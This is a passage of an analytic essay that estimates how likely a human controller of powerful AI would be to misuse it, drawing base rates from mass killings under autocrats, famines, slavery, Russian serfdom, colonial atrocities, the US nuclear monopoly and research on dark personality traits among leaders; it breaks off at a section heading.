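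A rate per country-year instead measures how often mass killings begin across countries. Forecasters who use one still have to separate new episodes from continuing ones. The Early Warning Project's *2014 State of the World* estimated that state-led mass killings were under way in about 5% of countries, near the lowest share since the Second World War. That is several times the share of countries where a new one starts each year, because episodes can last for decades.

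The rate per ruler comes closest to measuring how likely a person given control is to misuse it, provided that the sample contains only rulers with few checks. Most of the 1,500 rulers had to contend with parliaments, courts or elections. Suppose that 3,500 of the country-years were autocratic, that autocrats lasted seven years on average, and that 30 of the 35 rulers who started episodes were autocrats. Then 30 of about 500 autocrats started episodes, or 6%. Even among those 500, many needed the support of an army or a party to stay in power. Rummel's totals suggest that the rate would be higher among the least restrained, while Krain's results suggest that concentrated power raises the risk less than one would expect. A forecaster could reasonably go above 6% on this evidence, but the datasets don't show how far.

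The country-year rate is still useful for adjusting for the length of a reign. Thirty episodes in 3,500 autocratic country-years is a little under 1% a year, which comes to 6% over seven years, 16% over twenty and 35% over fifty. A controller of powerful AI might stay in power longer than any of these rulers. But the figures for longer reigns assume a constant annual risk, which is doubtful because nearly all of Harff's episodes began during or just after an upheaval.

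The choice of death threshold affects the estimate about as much as the choice of unit. By the lower estimates, 20 of the 37 episodes killed at least 50,000 people, but only four killed at least a million: Pakistan in 1971, Cambodia, Afghanistan from 1978 and Sudan from 1983. With a threshold of a million deaths, the rate is therefore four rulers out of 500, or 0.8%.

Harff's list includes China in 1959 for a campaign that killed 65,000 people, which corresponds to the suppression of Tibet. It omits the famine that was spreading through the rest of the country that year and would kill tens of millions.

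### Did the rulers know?

Herd argues that if most deaths under dictators came from ignorance and bad incentives, the historical record overstates how often rulers wanted people dead. He bases this on his ratio of ten famine deaths to every death from malice.

In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region in Khrushchev's Soviet Union, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other regions, and the state decorated him for it. The next year the region had little left to slaughter, deliveries collapsed, and Larionov killed himself. Nobody involved wanted less meat, but officials gave Khrushchev good news because he rewarded them for it.

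In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, forcing China's peasants into communes and setting extremely ambitious targets for grain and steel. Officials competed to report record harvests, and the state set its share of the grain based on those inflated reports. The economist Amartya Sen noted that at the height of the famine that followed, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. A campaign to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain made the famine worse, since sparrows also ate insects that damaged crops. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million, with many around 30 million.

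But ignorance explains the beginning of the famine much better than the end. In the summer of 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, Defence Minister Peng Dehuai, one of Mao's most senior colleagues, warned him about the Leap's failures. Mao purged Peng and launched a campaign against people who thought like him. Officials seized grain from villages that were already starving, and China kept exporting it. The death rate peaked in 1960. Historians disagree about how much of the famine local officials hid from Mao, and he retreated from the Leap late in 1960, but he had been warned more than a year earlier. The definition of mass death used here includes deaths a ruler knowingly accepts, so a large part of the toll probably counts.

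The ten-to-one ratio also depends heavily on China. Apart from the famine, Mao's campaigns killed perhaps 2 to 5 million people, so the ratio is roughly right for him. Under Stalin, the famine of 1932–33 killed some 6 to 8 million people, while executions and recorded deaths in the camps total about 2.5 million, so the ratio is around three to one. Under Hitler the ratio is reversed, because the Nazis killed more than 10 million civilians and prisoners, and when they starved people, as they did Soviet prisoners of war, they generally did it deliberately.

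The Russian famine of 1921–22 killed about 5 million people, which brings these famine deaths to a little over 40 million. The deliberate killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, plus those on Harff's list, come to between 25 and 40 million. So there were between one and two famine deaths for each deliberate killing. These totals are crude and leave out smaller famines, but no plausible correction would bring the ratio near ten. Counting the famine deaths after Lushan as knowingly accepted would push it well below one.

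Such decisions can move totals by tens of millions. Rummel at first left the Great Leap famine out of his count of democide. He later concluded that the government had caused it intentionally, and that was one of the two changes that raised his total to 262 million. (The other was a higher figure for colonial rule.)

### Famine and democracy

Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In his explanation, a free press tells the government that people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to care. China under Mao had neither a free press nor democratic elections.

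Sen's main example is India. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed some 2 to 3 million people. Sen later argued that Bengal had no exceptional shortage of food that year. Wartime spending had driven prices beyond what rural labourers could pay. Censorship kept the famine quiet until *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the dying. After independence in 1947, India had severe droughts, including in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1972–73, but no famine remotely on that scale. Governments responded with food distribution and public works.

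Critics reply that India's record improved well before it had democracy. British officials drew up famine codes in the 1880s, with rules for when relief should begin, and the country had no major famine between about 1908 and 1943. Even under democracy, demographers have found, deaths rose during the Maharashtra drought, perhaps by more than 100,000. Critics also point to Sudan in 1988, where an elected government let a famine spread through the rebellious south, and to Malawi in 2002. Defenders answer that these democracies were too new or too weak to count, but excluding them makes the claim harder to test as well as easier to defend.

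Sen himself made a serious qualification to this argument. He and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Great Leap famine had caused. Voters and newspapers noticed famines but tolerated chronic hunger.

The weaker claim, that elections and a free press make large famines much less likely, still holds. For judging rulers, it matters which of Sen's two mechanisms prevented famines, better information or the threat of being voted out. Better information would have helped Mao in 1958. It would have helped much less in Bengal, where British officials repeatedly asked London for grain shipments and the war cabinet refused most of them despite having the reports. The cabinet had a war to supply, and the people starving couldn't vote it out. A perfectly informed ruler who answers to nobody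 is in the same position, and how many people starve then depends on how much he cares about them.

### Ideological fanaticism

In an essay on the long-term dangers of ideological fanaticism, David Althaus and his co-authors list the worst deliberate mass killings of modern times and classify all but two as driven by fanaticism. They use "fanaticism" to mean roughly dogmatic certainty combined with a division of the world into good and evil and a willingness to inflict enormous harm for the cause.

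Readers objected that the table is selective because it leaves out famines and other unintended deaths. One reader called it circular to select intentional killings and then find fanatics behind them. Althaus and his co-authors reply that people also kill intentionally for land, for strategic advantage or out of megalomania, so the result could have been different. They add that including famines would change little. The list would gain Britain's colonial famines, the Chinese famine of 1907 and the Great Leap Forward, and they blame the last of these on fanaticism. They also question why a list that included famines should leave out epidemics or old age.

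Their main argument is that intended deaths reveal what rulers want. Advanced technology could end hunger and disease, and any remaining harm would depend on what its controllers wanted. A forecaster can therefore learn much more about such a future from deliberate killings than from deaths caused by incompetence.

The reply answers the charge of circularity. But although the table can show that most of the worst killers were fanatics, it leaves out fanatics who didn't kill, so it can't show how likely fanatics are to kill. Harff's data help fill that gap. She classified the rulers of East Germany, Laos, Saudi Arabia and apartheid South Africa as holding exclusionary ideologies, and none of those countries is on her list of genocides and politicides. In her model, such an ideology multiplied the odds of mass killing in a crisis by about 2.5, less than autocracy did. That is a substantial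 effect, but a ruler's ideology alone wouldn't make mass killing likely.

The label "fanatical" is also easy to apply after the fact. Between 500,000 and a million people died in Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66. A sociologist from Indonesia objected to the essay on the grounds that governments calling themselves liberal and rational had encouraged this violence. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had motivated it. That may be true, but if any ideology can be called fanatical once its followers commit massacres, the link between fanaticism and massacres is partly a matter of definition. Harff's coding avoids some of this problem, because she applied written criteria to governments that killed and governments that didn't, and a second team repeated the work.

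Excluding unintended deaths also discards evidence of the harm rulers do through indifference. After the Lushan conference, Mao may not have wanted anyone to starve, but he put other goals first. A controller of powerful AI with the same priorities could do vast harm without hating anybody.

### Mass death, permanent rule and extinction

The sample gives a usable starting range for mass death. About 6% of autocrats began a genocide or politicide of any size. At most 18 of the 500, or just under 4%, began one that killed at least 50,000. About 1% were responsible for a million deaths or more, counting Mao because of the famine. These rates are for reigns of about seven years, and the million-death figure is based on only five rulers.

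The evidence on permanent rule is indirect, but the rulers on Harff's list show how such men leave office. Mao, Khomeini and Hafez al-Assad died in power. Foreign armies drove out Idi Amin, Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein. Ferdinand Marcos and Suharto fell when they faced mass protests and their supporters deserted them. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency only after losing a referendum that his fellow commanders wouldn't let him overturn. Pierre Buyoya of Burundi handed over power after losing an election in 1993, then took it back in a coup three years later. Mass killers have more reason than most autocrats to fear life out of office, so they probably cling to power harder. But the pattern suggests that many rulers would have stayed indefinitely if death, invasion or desertion hadn't stopped them.

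No ruler has caused human extinction, mostly because none has had the means. Several have tried to wipe out an entire people. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly without advanced weapons. None of these rulers tried to end humanity, and they expected their own side to inherit the country. There is somewhat more precedent for extreme suffering. At the Khmer Rouge prison S-21, guards tortured and killed well over ten thousand people, mainly to extract confessions to imaginary plots. A ruler with no enemies left would have less use for confessions, but we can't tell from the historical record how many such rulers would go on torturing people anyway.

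## Slaveholders, colonisers and states with a weapon no one else had

Even the harshest autocrats depended on an army or a party, and some of their subjects could flee or rebel. Slaves, colonised peoples and the enemies of a state with a weapon no one else had usually had fewer ways to resist. In that respect, their position was closer to that of people living under a controller of powerful AI.

### Owners of people

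In 1860 about 390,000 Americans owned nearly four million people. State laws forbade owners to murder their slaves, but southern courts wouldn't hear a slave's testimony against a white person, so the law did little to restrain owners. Their financial interest restrained them more, because a healthy young field hand cost well over a thousand dollars and an owner who killed or crippled one lost the investment.

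Bennet Barrow, who owned a cotton plantation in Louisiana, recorded his whippings in a diary. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used the diary in *Time on the Cross* (1974), which argued that planters ran slavery as an efficient business and relied on rewards more than earlier historians had thought. They calculated from it that Barrow's field hands were whipped an average of 0.7 times each per year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that, on the same evidence, there was a whipping on the plantation every 4.56 days. Weiss, in a review essay on the book, thinks the 0.7 figure may have attracted more attention than any other calculation in it.

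Both figures come from the same 160 whippings in 1840 and 1841, but Fogel and Engerman divided by too many workers. According to a San José State University summary of the dispute, they used an inventory made when Barrow died in 1854. He then owned 200 slaves, of whom about 120 worked. The 1840 census lists only 129. If the same proportion worked, he had 77 hands, and the average was 1.03 whippings per hand a year.

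| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whippings per hand per year, 1854 workforce | 160 ÷ (120 × 2) | 0.67 |
| Whippings per hand per year, 1840 workforce | 160 ÷ (77.4 × 2) | 1.03 |
| Days between whippings on the plantation | 730 ÷ 160 | 4.56 |
| Field slaves whipped at least once | 60 ÷ 77 | 78% |

The last row uses figures from Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise on the diary. Most of the 17 field slaves who were not whipped were children or pregnant women. The exercise gives the period as 23 months instead of two years, which would raise the corrected average to 1.08 a year and shorten Gutman's interval to about 4.4 days. The San José summary gives the number of people Barrow whipped as 110, which would leave 19 of the 129 slaves unwhipped, although the summary gives 10. The figure of 60 out of 77 field slaves is easier to believe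 than the 110, because together they would mean that Barrow whipped 50 of the 52 slaves who didn't work in the fields, a group that included small children.

An average of 0.7 whippings per worker per year makes Barrow sound restrained, but a whipping every 4.56 days makes the plantation sound like a place of constant terror. The average is roughly how often a worker could expect to be whipped, while the interval is how often everyone might have to watch a whipping, since Barrow's were public. But the interval also depends on the size of the plantation. If Barrow had owned ten times as many people and treated each of them the same, it would have been about eleven hours.

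Neither rate shows what share of owners abused their slaves. Barrow was one owner in a region that had some 46,000 planters with twenty or more slaves by 1860, and nobody knows whether he was typical. Other evidence is less precise but covers more plantations. Planters' written instructions authorised overseers to whip and often set a maximum number of lashes, such as fifteen or a hundred. In the 1930s a government programme interviewed more than 2,300 former slaves, and their accounts confirm that whipping was widespread. Probably close to 100% of large owners whipped people or had others do it.

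### Profit and cruelty

Most of Barrow's violence had a commercial purpose. Nearly 80% of the reasons he recorded concerned poor work, such as picking dirty cotton. When a slave who said he had lost his sight refused for months to work, Barrow gave him 25 lashes and ordered him back to work, blind or not. Fogel and Engerman wrote that planters tried to use force "not cruelly, but optimally". According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they argued that whipping lasted longer in the South than in the free states because hunger and prison were more expensive punishments for a slaveholder than for a northern employer. This was presumably because the slaveholder lost the labour of anyone he starved or locked up. The reviewer thought their evidence on the number of whippings was thin, but reported their finding that sadistic masters were relatively rare.

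Barrow didn't think of himself as cruel. He called a neighbour the cruellest master he had ever known of, because the man had castrated three slaves. Yet Barrow set dogs on people, held their heads under water and made men wear women's clothes. In December 1839 he planned to spend Christmas exhibiting Dennis, a runaway whom a neighbouring overseer had just caught, on a scaffold in a red flannel cap. The display might have discouraged others from running away, and it might also have amused Barrow, but nobody can reliably tell from a diary how much each motive mattered.

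Owners also did great harm without anger. Fogel later concluded that masters overworked pregnant women so badly that infant death rates reached extraordinary levels. In a sample of 5,785 slave sales in New Orleans between 1804 and 1862, only 40 kept a husband and wife together, and 77% were sales of one person alone (Sutch, 2018, *The Economics of African American Slavery*). Sellers had a financial reason to break up families, because buyers generally paid less for people sold in family groups.

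Sexual abuse doesn't fit well under either profit or cruelty for its own sake. Fogel and Engerman denied that it was common, on the grounds that Nashville's brothels had no slave women. Sutch, who helped check their claims at the time, points out that the 1860 census they relied on didn't record slaves' occupations, so it would have shown no slave prostitutes even if there had been hundreds. He cites limited evidence that rape by overseers was not uncommon. These men wanted sex and could take it with almost no risk, and an owner with no financial worries would have had the same motive.

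### Russian serfdom

Russian nobles owned about 22 million serfs in the 1850s. In *Unfree Labor* (1987), Peter Kolchin found that Russian owners were far more likely than American slaveholders to live away from their estates, and that serfs ran more of their own affairs than American slaves did. The law forbade nobles to kill serfs, but nobles could flog them or exile them to Siberia. From 1767, the state also punished serfs who petitioned the sovereign against their masters.

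The most notorious owner was Darya Saltykova, whom a court convicted in 1768 of killing 38 of her serfs. Officials had ignored or dismissed complaints about her for years. Popular accounts of serfdom almost always cite her, but she became famous because she was exceptional.

Trials give a rough idea of how common such owners were. According to the historian Boris Mironov, about 2,800 landowners were tried for mistreating serfs between 1834 and 1845, and 630 were convicted. Russia had about 120,000 serf-owning nobles, so a little over 2% faced trial and about 0.5% were convicted. The true rate of extreme cruelty must have been higher, because serfs had little access to the courts. If only one cruel owner in five faced trial, and all the accused were guilty, the share would be nearly 12%.

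Ordinary violence was much more common. Steven Hoch's *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986) examines Petrovskoe, an estate in Tambov province with unusually good records. Hoch found that roughly four in five adult men there were flogged within about two years in the 1820s, close to the 80% of male field slaves whom Barrow whipped. The owner was usually absent, and his bailiff kept order with the help of the older serfs who headed households and benefited from making younger men work. Hoch also found that the serfs ate fairly well.

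Some owners thought they would profit more from order than from force. On the Sheremetev family's estate of Voshchazhnikovo, which Tracy Dennison describes in *The Institutional Framework of Russian Serfdom* (2011), officials charged fees to enforce contracts between serfs and to let them buy land in the owner's name. This gave the serfs something close to a legal system, but they had no one to appeal to if the owner broke his own rules.

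Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) compared Russian provinces before and after the abolition of serfdom in 1861, and found that freeing the serfs raised farm output and improved peasants' nutrition. This suggests that ordinary owners, including those who were not especially violent, had been keeping millions of people poorer and hungrier than they needed to be.

Very few American slaveholders or Russian serf owners gave up their power voluntarily. The American census of 1860 counted about 3,000 slaves freed by their owners in the previous year, or roughly one in 1,300. Southern laws made it difficult to free slaves, but slaveholders had written many of those laws. American slavery ended in a war, and the tsar ended serfdom by decree. This is some of the most discouraging historical evidence about permanent rule, because owners knew how their slaves lived and most of them kept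 them anyway.

### Leopold's two peoples

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, effectively as private property. He had to work with a parliament in Belgium but not in the Congo, where his agents set quotas for wild rubber, held women hostage until their husbands delivered it, and burned villages that fell short. Soldiers cut off hands, partly to prove to their officers that they hadn't wasted bullets. Nobody took a census at the start, so the death toll is uncertain, but historians generally put the fall in population in the millions, with disease and hunger killing more people than bullets did.

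Herd's opponent in a written debate, who posts as cousin_it, argues from this contrast that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power between ruler and ruled. Leopold treated the two peoples completely differently even though his character was the same. Similarly, a department head may bully a junior clerk more than a senior one. If the argument is right, studying a future controller's character is of limited use, because his subjects will be even more helpless than the Congolese were.

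Comparing one man's behaviour towards two groups is better than comparing two men, because it holds character fixed. But Belgium and the Congo differed in other ways. The Congo had rubber, and Leopold, who never went there, regarded its people as racially inferior. Herd's reply is about the rubber. The colony had nearly bankrupted Leopold before the pneumatic tyre created a rubber boom in the 1890s. The worst abuses came with the boom, when the price of rubber had changed much more than his power over the Congolese.

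Evidence from within the Congo also suggests that rubber mattered. Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero (2021) compared places just inside the old boundaries of two large rubber concessions with places just outside. More than a century later, people inside were poorer, less educated and less healthy, even though those just outside had also lived under Leopold and had no more say in how he governed.

Leopold wanted forced labour because it was profitable. Unpaid miners in Belgium's coal mines would have been very profitable too, but Belgians had courts, newspapers and, increasingly, votes, so he could use forced labour only in Africa. In the formula for misuse, rubber raised the probability that he would want to use forced labour, and the power gap raised the probability that no one would stop him. If either had been missing, the Congo would probably have suffered much less.

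Leopold is also only one man, and cousin_it chose him because the contrast is extreme. A fairer test is to list all the colonial powers. Around 1900 about ten countries held sizeable overseas colonies, if we count Leopold's colony as Belgium's and include Spain's colonies up to 1898. At least six of these countries (Belgium, Spain, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States) each caused the deaths of tens of thousands of colonised or conquered civilians in a single campaign or system between 1890 and 1935. Several had elected parliaments. The share would be far lower among individual colonial governors, most of whom never ran such a campaign. The cases are also less independent than they look. Spain forced Cuban civilians into guarded towns in 1896, and within ten years the Americans in the Philippines, the British in South Africa and the Germans in South West Africa were all using some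 kind of camp or guarded zone.

The British camps suggest that the treatment of powerless people also depends on whether anyone with power cares about them. During the Boer War the army held white Boer families and black Africans in separate camps, and disease killed large numbers in both. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised conditions in the white camps, the government sent a commission of women to inspect them, and the death rate there fell sharply. The commission didn't inspect the black camps. Neither group could resist the army, but the Boer families had people in London to speak for them.

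### People whose labour nobody needed

A controller with powerful AI wouldn't need to force anyone to gather rubber, so he might not share Leopold's motive. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and they fared no better than the Congolese under Leopold.

In 1830 Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to move the eastern Native American nations west of the Mississippi. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee and sent some 16,000 people west. Perhaps 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

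California was worse. Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), estimates that its Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many, and soldiers, militias and vigilantes killed at least 9,400 by his count. The state paid militias to hunt Native people, and the federal government reimbursed much of the cost. Some Californians wanted Native labour, and an 1850 law let them hold Native people as bound workers, but many settlers wanted Native people gone.

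The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, mostly through births. Owners whipped slaves and sold their children, but they had a strong financial reason to keep them alive. Settlers had no such reason to keep Native Americans alive. Being useful to the powerful may therefore protect people from mass death, but a controller whose AI does all the work would not need his subjects' labour.

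Herd would answer that the settlers still wanted the land. That is correct, and it makes the case weaker evidence about a ruler who has more land and resources than he could ever use. cousin_it doubts that such abundance would remove the motive for abuse, because a ruler with plenty to spare might prefer to spend it on new creatures of his own design, or keep only the people he liked. No coloniser had that option, so history can't settle the question.

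### Farmed animals and pets

The power gap alone does not determine how people treat the weak. Neither dogs nor pigs can vote, sue or organise a revolt, but dogs generally fare better. Most owners look after their dogs, and Herd counts the way people treat pets as evidence that people are usually kind to those in their power.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Many sows spend their pregnancies in crates too narrow to turn around in. Someone who kept a dog that way could face prosecution in much of the United States, but many states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. Few farmers or shoppers enjoy the suffering, but crates and crowded sheds make meat cheaper, and shoppers don't see the conditions when they buy it.

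Readers who think that animals matter little won't count this as abuse. If it does count, a very high share of people take part, because most adults in rich countries buy meat, eggs or milk from such farms, and each buyer gains little by it. The share who torture pets for pleasure is tiny by comparison. Affection evidently protects some of the powerless very well, but people feel it for only a few of them. The hope that a controller would be kind therefore depends on whether he would see the rest of humanity more as people see their dogs or as they see chickens.

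### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This period is the closest historical case to a single state having a decisive weapon, although the bomb proved less decisive than many people assumed.

American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, most of them civilians. President Harry Truman then forbade dropping a third without his express permission, and told his cabinet he disliked the idea of killing another 100,000 people. Japan surrendered within days.

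Over the next few years several prominent people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that such thinking was more common in the government and the air force than historians had realised, and that it continued after the Soviet test. But Truman never adopted it. In 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he was ready to bomb Soviet nuclear sites.

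Historians give several reasons for this restraint. The first is that the stockpile was small, with 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected 2.7 million deaths, but concluded that the attack alone wouldn't bring about a Soviet surrender or prevent the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s, so they saw less need to hurry.

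Other explanations concern what Americans were willing to do. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces a growing revulsion against using the bomb. Truman came to regard it as a weapon for killing women and children, unlike ordinary military weapons. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States didn't exploit its monopoly and finds no single sufficient explanation. There were also domestic checks. Only Congress could declare war, voters wanted the troops home, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bombs under civilian control.

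The scarcity of bombs, the doubts about winning and the domestic checks wouldn't restrain a controller of powerful AI. Moral reluctance is the only reason historians give that would still apply. It was real, but nobody knows whether it would have been enough on its own, because the United States never had the means to win such a war easily.

Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/2 before any cases, and a single case moves it by only 1/6 in either direction. If the event is an attempt to use the monopoly to conquer or destroy every rival, the record is none out of one, and the rule gives 1/3. If the event is using the weapon to kill at least 100,000 people, mostly civilians, the record is one out of one, and the rule gives 2/3. (A reader who believes that the bombings saved lives by ending the war may not want to call them misuse.) Truman was also the only president during the monopoly, and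 Stalin might have acted very differently if he had got the bomb first.

Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, all against opponents who couldn't retaliate with gas. During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas, but none used it against the others on the battlefield, where each could expect retaliation. This is some of the best evidence for cousin_it's view that people behave worse towards those who can't hit back. It doesn't give a rate of misuse, because nobody remembers the many colonial campaigns in which a government had gas and didn't use it.

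### Why the samples disagree

| Who held the power | What limited it | What counts as abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American slaveholders | Mainly the price of a slave | Whipping people | Nearly all |
| Russian serf owners, 1834–45 | Weak courts, need for labour | Cruelty that led to a trial | About 2%, probably far too low |
| Colonial powers, 1890–1935 | Opinion at home | Tens of thousands of civilian deaths in one campaign or system | At least 6 of 10 |
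| United States, 1945–49 | Few bombs, norms, Congress | War to keep the monopoly | 0 of 1 |
| Buyers of animal products | Cruelty laws with exemptions for farms | Paying for harsh farming | Nearly all, if animals count |

What the powerful stood to gain explains most of the disagreement. When they could take something valuable from people who couldn't resist, nearly all of them did, and they usually found a justification. A small minority hurt people for pleasure alone. Judging by the Russian trials, that minority was a few percent, or perhaps ten percent if most of the guilty escaped the courts. This estimate is weak, but a better one is hard to find.

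Mass death falls in between. It was most common where the victims lived on land that others wanted, as in California, or where somebody profited so quickly that he didn't care whether they survived, as in the Congo. A colonial power had decades in which to commit an atrocity and many officials who might order one, so the share of colonial powers that committed at least one should be higher than the share of individual rulers who did. The rate for whole countries may be more relevant to a controller who stays in power for decades and acts through thousands of obedient AI systems.

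The very high shares also rest on less independent evidence than the number of slaveholders suggests. American owners lived under similar laws, sold cotton in the same market and heard many of the same sermons in defence of slavery. If the correlation between any two owners' behaviour were only 0.1, all 390,000 of them would count as about ten independent cases under the formula for effective sample size. Ten cases are enough to show that ordinary people can hold others in bondage for generations, but too few to show that every society with the same opportunity would do it.

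## Who comes to control powerful AI

Most slaveholders inherited or bought their power under laws that already allowed it, so they were fairly typical members of their class. Someone who controls powerful AI will instead have built a company, won an election, risen through an army or taken control by force, and each of these routes favours some kinds of people over others. The likely behaviour of a randomly chosen person is therefore a poor starting point for estimating how likely controllers are to misuse powerful AI.

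### The selection formula

A *selection effect* is a difference between the people who reach a position and the population they come from, caused by how people reach it. Suppose a share *p* of people have some trait, such as a marked lack of empathy, and they are *k* times as likely as everyone else to reach power. Their share among the powerful is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

When *p* is 1% and *k* is 10, the formula gives 9.2%. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the trait. If 1 in 100 of them reaches power, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others, the powerful will include 1 person with the trait for every 9.9 without it. The formula is equivalent to Bayes' theorem, with *k* multiplying the odds that a person has the trait.

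Most people who reach power do so in several steps, and small advantages at each step multiply. Someone who is twice as likely as his colleagues to win each of four promotions is 16 times as likely to win all four. If a trait found in 1% of people gives them this advantage, 14% of those at the top will have it. But people with a rare trait usually remain a minority. To make up half of the powerful, people with a 1% trait would have to be 99 times as likely as others to reach power.

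### How common dark traits are

Psychologists who study harmful personalities usually measure four *dark traits*. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for gain, and sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others. All four traits vary by degree, so *p* depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

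*What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits in people who might control advanced AI, collects the main estimates of how common those traits are. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples of adults from Western countries and put psychopathy at 4.5%. Using a checklist that gives heavy weight to criminal behaviour, they got 1.2%. For narcissistic personality disorder, the same survey of 43,093 American adults yields either 6.2% or 1.0%. The higher figure includes people if at least one symptom causes trouble at work or in social life, while the lower one includes them only if every symptom causes distress or impairment. The stricter rule leaves out people who are comfortable with their narcissism, and the essay argues that these people are more worrying.

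The essay also reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some respondents were surely joking or careless, and wishing an enemy ill is far from preparing to torture people. Still, given these answers, a *p* of 1% for serious ill will doesn't seem alarmist.

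The right *p* also depends on the country. People in less democratic countries report more dark personality traits, according to Dolan (2025), *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*. That comparison can't show whether autocracy makes people harsher or whether harsher people tolerate autocracy.

### Whether dark traits help people rise

Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in samples of managers, executives and a few other professions, including advertising. Going from 4.5% to 12.9% implies a *k* of about 3. But that figure is for managers in general, and few of them run anything large.

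Other evidence is mixed. People high in psychopathy are more likely than others to end up in prison or homeless. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found that those who make it into corporate jobs get poor reviews from subordinates, but they communicate well, and supervisors, who decide on promotions, sometimes rate them highly. Among politicians, candidates for German state parliaments rated themselves 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on dark traits than German students did, on a five-point scale. Danish politicians, however, rate themselves as more honest and humble than Danish voters do. They may actually be more honest and humble, or they may just be better at presenting themselves well on questionnaires.

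*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) suggests why the evidence is mixed. Psychopathy has a cold, manipulative side and an impulsive side, and impulsive people get caught. A callous person with good self-control may never end up in prison or treatment, so he won't appear in studies of prisoners or patients. If this is right, *k* is below 1 for the impulsive side and well above 1 for the cold side, and we can learn little about successful psychopaths from research on diagnosed ones.

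### Rating leaders from a distance

Leaders seldom sit personality tests, and those who do can lie, so researchers have analysed their speeches or asked experts to fill in personality questionnaires about them. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) used expert ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. About six scholars rated each candidate from 0 to 4 on two statements per trait, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". They then compared 14 successful politicians whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi, with the other 143 candidates.

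| Trait | Autocrats | Others | Gap in standard deviations, as published | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Nai and Toros understate the gaps because they calculated them as 2t/√df, where *t* is the test statistic and *df* (here 155) is the degrees of freedom. That formula works only when the two groups are about the same size. For groups of 14 and 143, the correct one is t√(1/14 + 1/143), which gives gaps about 1.7 times as large.

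A gap of one standard deviation matters most at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, 9.2% of the autocrats exceed a level that 1% of ordinary candidates exceed, which corresponds to a *k* of 10. But all fourteen autocrats are on the right, and compared with other right-wing candidates, the corrected gap is 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations, which lowers *k* to between 4 and 6.

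These ratings are less trustworthy because the scholars knew what the politicians had done. Someone who has watched a president jail journalists will probably rate him as callous, and that rating is then partly a measure of the jailing. Nai and Toros didn't ask the scholars who was an autocrat, but the scholars would have known from the news. Students gave similar ratings to the experts, but this is less reassuring because they had access to the same news. If half of the one-standard-deviation gap comes from reputation, *k* falls from 10 to about 3.5.

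People who know a leader personally don't agree much either. *What is malevolence?* describes a study of 91 people in leadership jobs, from junior managers to company founders, and their subordinates. The correlation between the leaders' ratings of their own psychopathy and their subordinates' ratings of them was 0.26, so either set of ratings accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Ratings from a distance are probably good enough to show that strongmen as a group score higher than other politicians, but they are a poor basis for diagnosing any one strongman. The scale also doesn't separate autocrats from democrats cleanly. Emmanuel Macron, for example, scored above 3.5 for narcissism, higher than the average autocrat.

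### The case against malevolent leaders

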